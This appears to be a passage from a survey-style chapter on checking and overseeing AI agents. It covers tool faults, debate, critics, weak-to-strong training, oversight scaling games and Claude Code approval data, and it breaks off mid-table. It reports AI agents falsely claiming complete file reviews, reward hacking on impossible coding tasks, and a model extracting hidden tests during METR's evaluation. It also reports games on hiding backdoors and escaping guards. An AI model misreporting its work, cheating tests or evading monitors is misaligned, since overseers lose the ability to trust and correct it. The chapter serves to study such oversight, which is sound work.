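In the experiments described so far, the commands' output was true, even when the agent misread it, but tools can also fail. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials with six models in which the experimenters introduced faults into the tools. Agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials that had no fault.

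Those false alarms make the 58.8 per cent detection rate less useful when faults are rare. Suppose one run in a hundred contains a plausible wrong value. Out of 10,000 runs, the agents would raise about 59 correct alarms and 2,650 false ones, so only about 2 per cent of alarms would be correct. Telling the agents to check after every tool call did not close the gap between the two kinds of fault. Models trained for reasoning noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts and changed their plans more often, but recovered no better.

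A smaller experiment had more success with compulsory checks. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems and calculator-like tools. A hidden program replaced at most one tool result per trial with a plausible wrong one. The agents worked under four conditions: no special check, a compulsory review before the final answer, an optional review by a fresh copy of the model, and an optional check by a different mathematical method, such as substituting a root back into its equation.

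Without the corruption, both models got every graded answer right when they had no special check. These are the results from the 220 graded trials in which a wrong tool result reached the agent:

| Arrangement | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No special check | 21 of 29 | 22 of 27 |
| Compulsory review | 28 of 28 | 27 of 27 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 23 of 29 | 20 of 25 |
| Optional different method | 23 of 29 | 22 of 26 |

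The optional checks hardly helped because the agents rarely used them. They used the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the other optional check in 19 of 55. When they did, the final answer was right in all but one case, but agents may have asked for help mainly when the error was obvious. The experiment therefore can't show how the optional checks would have compared with the compulsory review if agents had always used them.

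The set-up also partly explains the perfect score for compulsory review. When one tool returned 88/5 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3, Sonnet worked out without a tool that the answer should be 16. It then repeated the call and received the correct value, because the program never corrupted a second result. The agent repeated a call in this way in 11 of the 55 trials with a compulsory review. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi acknowledge that the problems were easy enough to solve without tools. Arithmetic would not help the retailer's agent with a faulty monitoring page, and neither would repeating the call, since the page would probably show the same wrong backup status again.

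Persistent faults are much more damaging than isolated ones. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on multi-step factual questions, where it scored 65.8 out of 100 with accurate search results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 when every result was misleading. It did much better when only the first result was wrong. A small Qwen model with a calculator showed the same pattern in school mathematics. It got 83 per cent right when the calculator worked, 52 per cent without the calculator's results and 14 per cent when the calculator kept giving wrong ones.

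Telling agents to be sceptical brought only modest gains. Zhang and colleagues found that rejecting evidence helped only when the agent had something reliable to use instead. In the case of the missing backup, the agent's only safe option may be to stop and ask the engineer.

### Replacing the author as checker

The model that did the work may be the wrong one to interpret the output, even when the output is accurate. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, tested this in a commercial business assistant made by his company, Leni. Claude Opus 4.6 edited spreadsheets for 400 benchmark tasks using a software library that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them. A separate spreadsheet program calculated the results, and a small language model trained for this job compared them with the instructions. If the small model flagged a discrepancy, Opus tried to fix it.

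The check ran on 397 of the tasks. Opus had got 357 right and 40 wrong. The small model flagged 8 of the wrong spreadsheets and none of the right ones, and Opus repaired 6 of the 8. Dastidar describes the effect of such a check with

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr,

where p is the probability that work is right before the check and p′ is the probability afterwards. The check catches a share c of errors, and the agent repairs a share r of those. It also flags a share f of right work, and an attempted repair breaks a share b of that. Here c was 0.20, r was 0.75 and f was zero, so accuracy rose from 89.9 to 91.4 per cent.

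The small model missed four in five errors, yet 92 per cent of the spreadsheets it approved were right. The checks in Luo and colleagues' experiment missed fewer than two in five, but only about half of the solutions they passed were right, because more of the solutions were wrong before they were checked.

Dastidar then let Opus compare the calculated values itself, and the number of rescued spreadsheets fell from 6 to 2. Opus had the same calculated values as the small model, so the difference came from how it interpreted them. Dastidar thinks this happened because a model that wrote a spreadsheet tends to rationalise its contents instead of flagging them. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that models more readily accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family.

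However, the experiment is too small to establish this explanation, since it was a single run and the difference was four spreadsheets out of 400. The replacement also changed two things at once, because the small model was both independent and specially trained. Dastidar acknowledges that he did not test a general model that had neither written the spreadsheet nor been trained for the comparison, which would be needed to separate the two effects. He also notes that the company was evaluating its own product.

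### Reports of reviews that never took place

An overseer often sees only the agent's account of its checks. According to Wang and colleagues, coding agents in one experiment skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agents claimed to have reviewed everything or did not disclose the omission. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment.

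The researchers gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code or checking mathematical proofs. All the files for a task fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to mislead. Each model did each task 20 times, except for one model that refused three of the tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

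Smyth and colleagues used the record of commands and outputs to determine which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agent left files unopened in 774 runs. Another language model then compared each final report with the list of unopened files. In 409 of the 774 runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. It did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in only 152.

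An explicit claim of full coverage was weak evidence, because at most 47 per cent of such claims could have been true. This upper bound assumes that the agent claimed full coverage in all 366 complete runs.

The models misled their users in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and admitted that the review was incomplete in the other 25. Grok 4.6 made that false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in 54 it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents made them open more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

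The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. An agent can't find a defect in a file it never opened, so this difference doesn't show that the false claim caused the misses. However, the claim does remove the user's reason to look for the missed defects.

Smyth and colleagues' definition of overclaiming requires no judgement about the agent's intentions. It also allows a simple external check, because a short program can list the unopened files without relying on the agent's report. But the program can't show whether the agent understood the files it did open. Agents also make similar false reports in real use.

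### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can truthfully report that the tests pass without having done the task. This is reward hacking, and it is hard to measure because researchers have to decide whether an unusual solution is clever or illegitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids most of this difficulty by changing coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. For example, the instructions might require a program to keep leading zeros, while a test passes only if the program removes them. An agent that follows the instructions fails that test, so passing it is evidence of cheating.

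Frontier models frequently cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more often. The design makes cheating easy to recognise, but only on impossible tasks. Agents may behave differently when they can pass honestly, so the results don't show how often the same models would cheat on solvable tasks.

The problem also appeared in an evaluation that wasn't designed to study it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here meant exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In some attempts the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

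The evaluation was meant to produce a 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the cheating:

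| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, even though all of them come from the same model and the same attempts. Each way of scoring has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

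METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

All three estimates also depend on METR detecting the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as a success under every method. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had found related incidents. It added that a future model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who tests a model only before release, without deep access to the developer's internal systems, could not tell whether such a model had stopped cheating or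 learned to hide it.

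## Experiments on people and weaker models as overseers

When an agent's own checks and reports are unreliable, someone else has to judge its work, and that overseer may know less than the agent. For example, the retailer's engineer may never have used the new database, while the agent's training included the database's manuals. To measure how well such an overseer judges, researchers need to know the right answer and keep it from the overseer.

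Cotra proposed an experimental design known as sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues built a research programme around it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The model's ability at some task lies between that of two groups of people. The less expert group tries to get good answers with the model's help, and the more expert group only scores the results. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the test. A method that works here might also work on tasks where nobody is more expert than the model.

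In the first test, people questioned a language model in conversation while they answered hard questions. They did better than unaided people and better than the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the gain may have come simply from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

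That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows 30 per cent of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75 per cent of the time. Together they score 30 + 0.7 × 75 = 82.5 per cent. The advantage disappears once a newer model also knows everything the person knows.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

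Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help very little. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

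Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's answers. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. Their overall score implies they got about 100 of the other 576 wrong, so disagreeing with the model lost them more correct answers than it gained.

Participants still trusted the model too much when it was wrong. On those questions, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 2.2 on average, compared with 4.5 when the model was right. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This half moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, but were not significantly more accurate overall.

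In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote long answers that participants could check online. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the model's answer before searching, so the experiment can't show whether they would have searched better without it. The results suggest that an engineer who first reads the agent's report of a successful migration may then find reasons to believe it. To guard against this, she could look at last month's customer count before opening the report.

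Over-reliance also occurs outside these two experiments. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better at the task than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

Approval fatigue is a separate problem, and these experiments reveal little about it, because answering four questions in about half an hour is very different from handling 400 approvals in a day. According to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, mental load makes people rely more on automated advice. To test fatigue directly, researchers could plant destructive commands early and late in a long session and compare how many the engineer stops each time.

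### Critics that point out faults

A second model can look for faults in the work, so that the overseer only has to judge whether each alleged fault is real. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained such a critic at OpenAI and named it CriticGPT. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and tried to confirm that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. Models then wrote several critiques of the altered code, the contractors rated them, and a reward model learned to predict the ratings. Reinforcement learning adjusted CriticGPT to score well with the reward model. Finally, a search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

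score + k × (number of passages criticised),

where score is the reward model's rating and a larger k favours longer critiques.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT also reported more trivial faults and more bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working without it.

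In another test, the critic reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases. Contractors who reviewed such answers without a critique did so in only 6 per cent of cases. The comparison may make the critic look better than it is, because the 24 per cent covers only answers it had flagged, and the reviewers read its critique before rating them.

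*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answers. A critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The comparison condition had no critic.

They scored the judge by macro-F1. For right answers and wrong answers separately, this takes

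F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct and R is the share of such answers that it identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that approves everything scores zero on wrong answers, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 50 per cent.

| Strong model and judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
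|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. The judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. Because these two differences occurred together, and in only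 two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before deployment. The retailer could give the critic and the judge a hundred old migrations with known faults, see which is better at finding them, and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic reports. Rebuttals would probably not be worth including, since removing them made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy.

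### Debate before human and model judges

The theorems about debate assume a judge who follows fixed rules or makes reliable judgements. Experiments replace that judge with ordinary people or weaker models. The debaters are usually two copies of a strong model defending opposite answers. The standard comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer the experimenters assign. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent.

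In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debaters had read a story that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Another 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. Elasky and colleagues report that the gains over consultancy were smaller in these subjects, and that debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. Part of the success in Khan and colleagues' study may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

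In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a false belief. They wrote pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of their 507 participants began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

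Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance, so it would have risen to 50 per cent even if the debate had only shaken people's confidence and made them guess. The percentages correspond to groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups this small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance.

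Judges were right more often when they were confident. Among judgements that people made after a debate with at least 85 per cent confidence, 75 per cent were right, compared with 61 per cent overall. These confident judgements made up 28 per cent of the total, so an organisation that accepted only them would need another way to decide the rest. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3 per cent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

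Model judges gained much less. The table gives their accuracy when Carro and colleagues didn't instruct them to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these judges already got most of the answers right, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. When the instructions gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false general belief, it chose the right statement 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in the same situation, but only from 4 to 20 per cent.

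Several copies of one model also make a poor panel of judges. In panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges that discussed the debate, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Diversity seems to matter for the same reason as in Lu and colleagues' experiments, where models were most likely to accept wrong answers from models in their own family.

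### Training against a judge that can be fooled

The debaters in Carro's and Elasky's experiments had no special training in debate. Training a model to convince a judge could lead to reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent this. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdict supplies the reward.

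Their solver, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to answer competition-style mathematics problems. In the baseline, a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward r was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic, which earned 1 − r. The judge never changed, and the researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

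In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. The peak was 72.6 per cent for the baseline and 77.3 per cent when the answer key supplied the reward. The stability matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

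The result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits can also keep a critic from properly explaining a real fault. Without these restrictions, they expect debaters to learn to fool the judge by default. A concurrent 2026 study by Wells and colleagues supports their concern, as the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

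Kenton and colleagues also found that an even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but that a rebuttal by the solver could make up for this. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from rebuttals with untrained debaters. Rebuttals may be more useful once training has taught the critic to make convincing false objections.

### What persuasive AI means for human judges

People also respond to the quantity of argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far people agreed with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it in writing with a persuader. The persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters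 did. The debaters who returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI were still 4.1 points behind the AI afterwards.

The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write about as much as the debaters and as slowly. Its messages then averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, whereas before they had averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. The estimated difference from the coached debaters was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±1.7 points. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners rarely noticed the false claims. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of inaccurate claims.

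This is a reason for caution when judging an agent's work from the agent's own account, which is similar to consultancy. It does not show that debate misleads human judges, because each listener heard only one persuader and the policy questions had no right answers. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a true claim beats a false one when an equally capable opponent contests it. But it suggests that a human expert arguing against an AI in writing would be at a disadvantage, and that judges need the opponent to expose false claims. It is also another reason to limit the length of each turn.

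Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. This fading would not protect an engineer who approves a deletion immediately after reading the argument for it.

### Weak teachers and strong students

A weak overseer can also label training examples instead of judging every finished piece of work. Burns and colleagues introduced a test of this in 2023, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes its three steps. Researchers first train a small model on correct labels. They then train a large model, the student, on labels that the small model produces. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

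PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is 12/20, or 60 per cent. Calculating it requires correct labels for the task, because both the weak model and the ceiling depend on them.

A student can do better than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes have no pattern. Suppose the teacher mislabels a random 20 per cent of database migrations. The correct rule still fits the labels best, and a student that already understands databases may learn that rule instead of the noise. But if the teacher always approves migrations that drop leading zeros, that mistake is also a consistent rule, and the student can learn it just as well.

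Burns and colleagues showed that weak supervision can bring out abilities a stronger model already has. They also proposed changing the training objective to reinforce the stronger model's confidence in its own predictions, so that it copies fewer of its weaker supervisor's mistakes.

Later experiments show that the gain can be fragile. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the weak model was a small network with 85.1 per cent accuracy. A student with 75 labelled examples memorised them and scored about the same as its teacher on new data. With 2,000 examples, it outperformed the teacher. With 20,000, it outperformed the teacher early in training but then got worse, presumably because it began to fit the teacher's mistakes. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when teacher and student were closer in size. A model with 7 billion parameters improved more under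 a teacher of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. This result is discouraging for people who hope to supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

For their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues calculated the same kind of ratio, with the baseline's peak accuracy in place of the weak model's score. Adding the critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 per cent, of the gain the answer key would have given.

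### How oversight changes with the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen model becomes stronger. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent called Houdini. In Mafia, villagers have to identify a secret enemy among them. In the debate game, the guard is the judge. In Backdoor Code, the guard inspects a program for hidden malicious behaviour. In Wargames, the guard tries to keep a fictional AI from escaping, and another model decides what happens.

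Each model received a separate Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. A guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game at all. Above that, its rating rises in a straight line until it levels off because the model can't play any better. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game. For the four oversight games, they projected success from fitted lines, assuming the lines never level off.

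The effect of general ability differed between games. In Mafia, it helped the guards more than their opponent. On one set of debate questions, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters didn't become harder to judge, but on another set, general ability made little difference to either side. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more. Stronger attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they were no better at hiding the working ones.

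The researchers used these lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The guard then has an even chance against a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each guard has a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, each guard succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but all four succeed 52 per cent of the time.

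For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates with the best number of steps:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. The estimates fall further for larger gaps.

These rates depend on other assumptions besides the straight lines. The calculation multiplies the success rates of the individual steps, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent. That assumption is wrong if a model passes inspection because of a flaw that its successor shares. The calculation also treats every model that passes as trustworthy in its next role, although the researchers tested only single games. The opponents in those games were models instructed to deceive, which may behave differently from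 a model that has learned to deceive through training. The result is more useful for comparing oversight methods than for making forecasts about any real system.

### Short questions with known answers

Most of these experiments are limited by their use of short tasks with known answers. The judge chooses between two statements, or reads a small program or the solution to one mathematics problem. A database migration, by contrast, involves hundreds of commands, its worst fault may lie in how several of them interact, and nobody may know for years whether it succeeded. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their tests did not cover work spread over several files, and Elasky and colleagues treat the extension to work that is harder to check as an untested hypothesis. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, comes closer to real disputes by using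 121 claims about COVID-19 and judges with opposing beliefs, but expert fact-checking still supplied the right answers.

The best reply is that researchers need the right answers to count an overseer's mistakes, but the model and the judge don't have to see them. Kenton and colleagues didn't use the answer key in the training or the judge's verdicts, so the model learned under the same conditions as on a task that has no key. If a critic learns to fool the judge on mathematics problems, there is little reason to trust the same setup with migration plans. The reply is weaker when a method succeeds on mathematics problems, because a judge that can follow a short proof may still lose track of a long migration.

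Oversight of longer work could be tested by planting faults, as contractors did when they put bugs into real code for CriticGPT's training data. An engineer could take the full records of completed migrations, remove the leading zeros from some telephone numbers or disconnect a billing script, and count how many of these faults an overseer finds. The test would be long and realistic but still have known answers. It would cover only the faults someone thought to plant, and McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ considerably from the mistakes models make on their own.

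## Records and incident reports from deployed agents

Some companies keep records that show how people supervise agents in their own work. Experiments with planted faults don't show this, though they can measure how many errors an overseer misses in a test. The most useful records include the total number of sessions, actions or code changes in which an event could have happened. Without that total, a reader who learns that agents deleted ten databases can't tell whether one migration in twenty goes wrong or one in twenty million.

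### How users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also makes a coding agent called Claude Code. In early 2026, the agent asked users to approve each action unless they turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used these controls, based on millions of interactions.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

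Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that account, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions were unrelated to danger. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent of them, and the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7 per cent. The records also can't show how often a user should have interrupted and didn't.

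The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

A second set of records covers 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a single command. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls, and 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible.

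Even at a share of 0.8 per cent, irreversible actions can matter in long tasks. If they were spread evenly and independently, a migration of 400 commands would contain about three, and 96 per cent of such migrations would contain at least one. But these actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and many may be ordinary, since Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

Claude produced all these labels, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In validation, they found that Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so they treat the 73 per cent as an upper bound. The irreversible share could be too low. Claude can easily recognise that sending an email is irreversible, but it would probably label use of the retailer's undocumented copying tool as harmless copying, just as the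 agent did.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes the high approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

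A high approval rate alone can't prove that a reviewer is inattentive. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts. A reviewer who approves 97 per cent might be stopping every dangerous command or none of them. To find out which, someone has to plant dangerous commands and count how many the reviewer stops.

In a test of this kind commissioned by Anthropic, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it caused no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, which reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as harmful, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

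Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is more direct evidence of fatigue than that from the earlier experiments on over-reliance, which used short tasks. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster.

The classifier and the testers also tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands each day, but the study didn't test that.

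These results come from a company testing its own product while making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas the retailer's engineer would be protecting her own customers' records. The article also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it would have missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

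Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

This comparison is hard to interpret because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 manual sessions are flagged and about 6 of those contain serious harm, while 260 of 10,000 auto mode sessions are flagged, mostly for minor problems, and about 6 of those contain serious harm. The percentages would be close to the ones Anthropic reports, even though both modes caused about the same amount of serious harm. The comparison is also hard to interpret because users chose their own mode and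 a model graded the sessions.

### Twice as many code changes

Most teams of programmers submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

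By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. AI may not account for all of the increase, because the 2.09 figure includes the effect of changes that affected everyone at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers with others at the company in the same month, their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

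Human review didn't keep up. The table gives the approximate share of pull requests that received each kind of review:

| Kind of review | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
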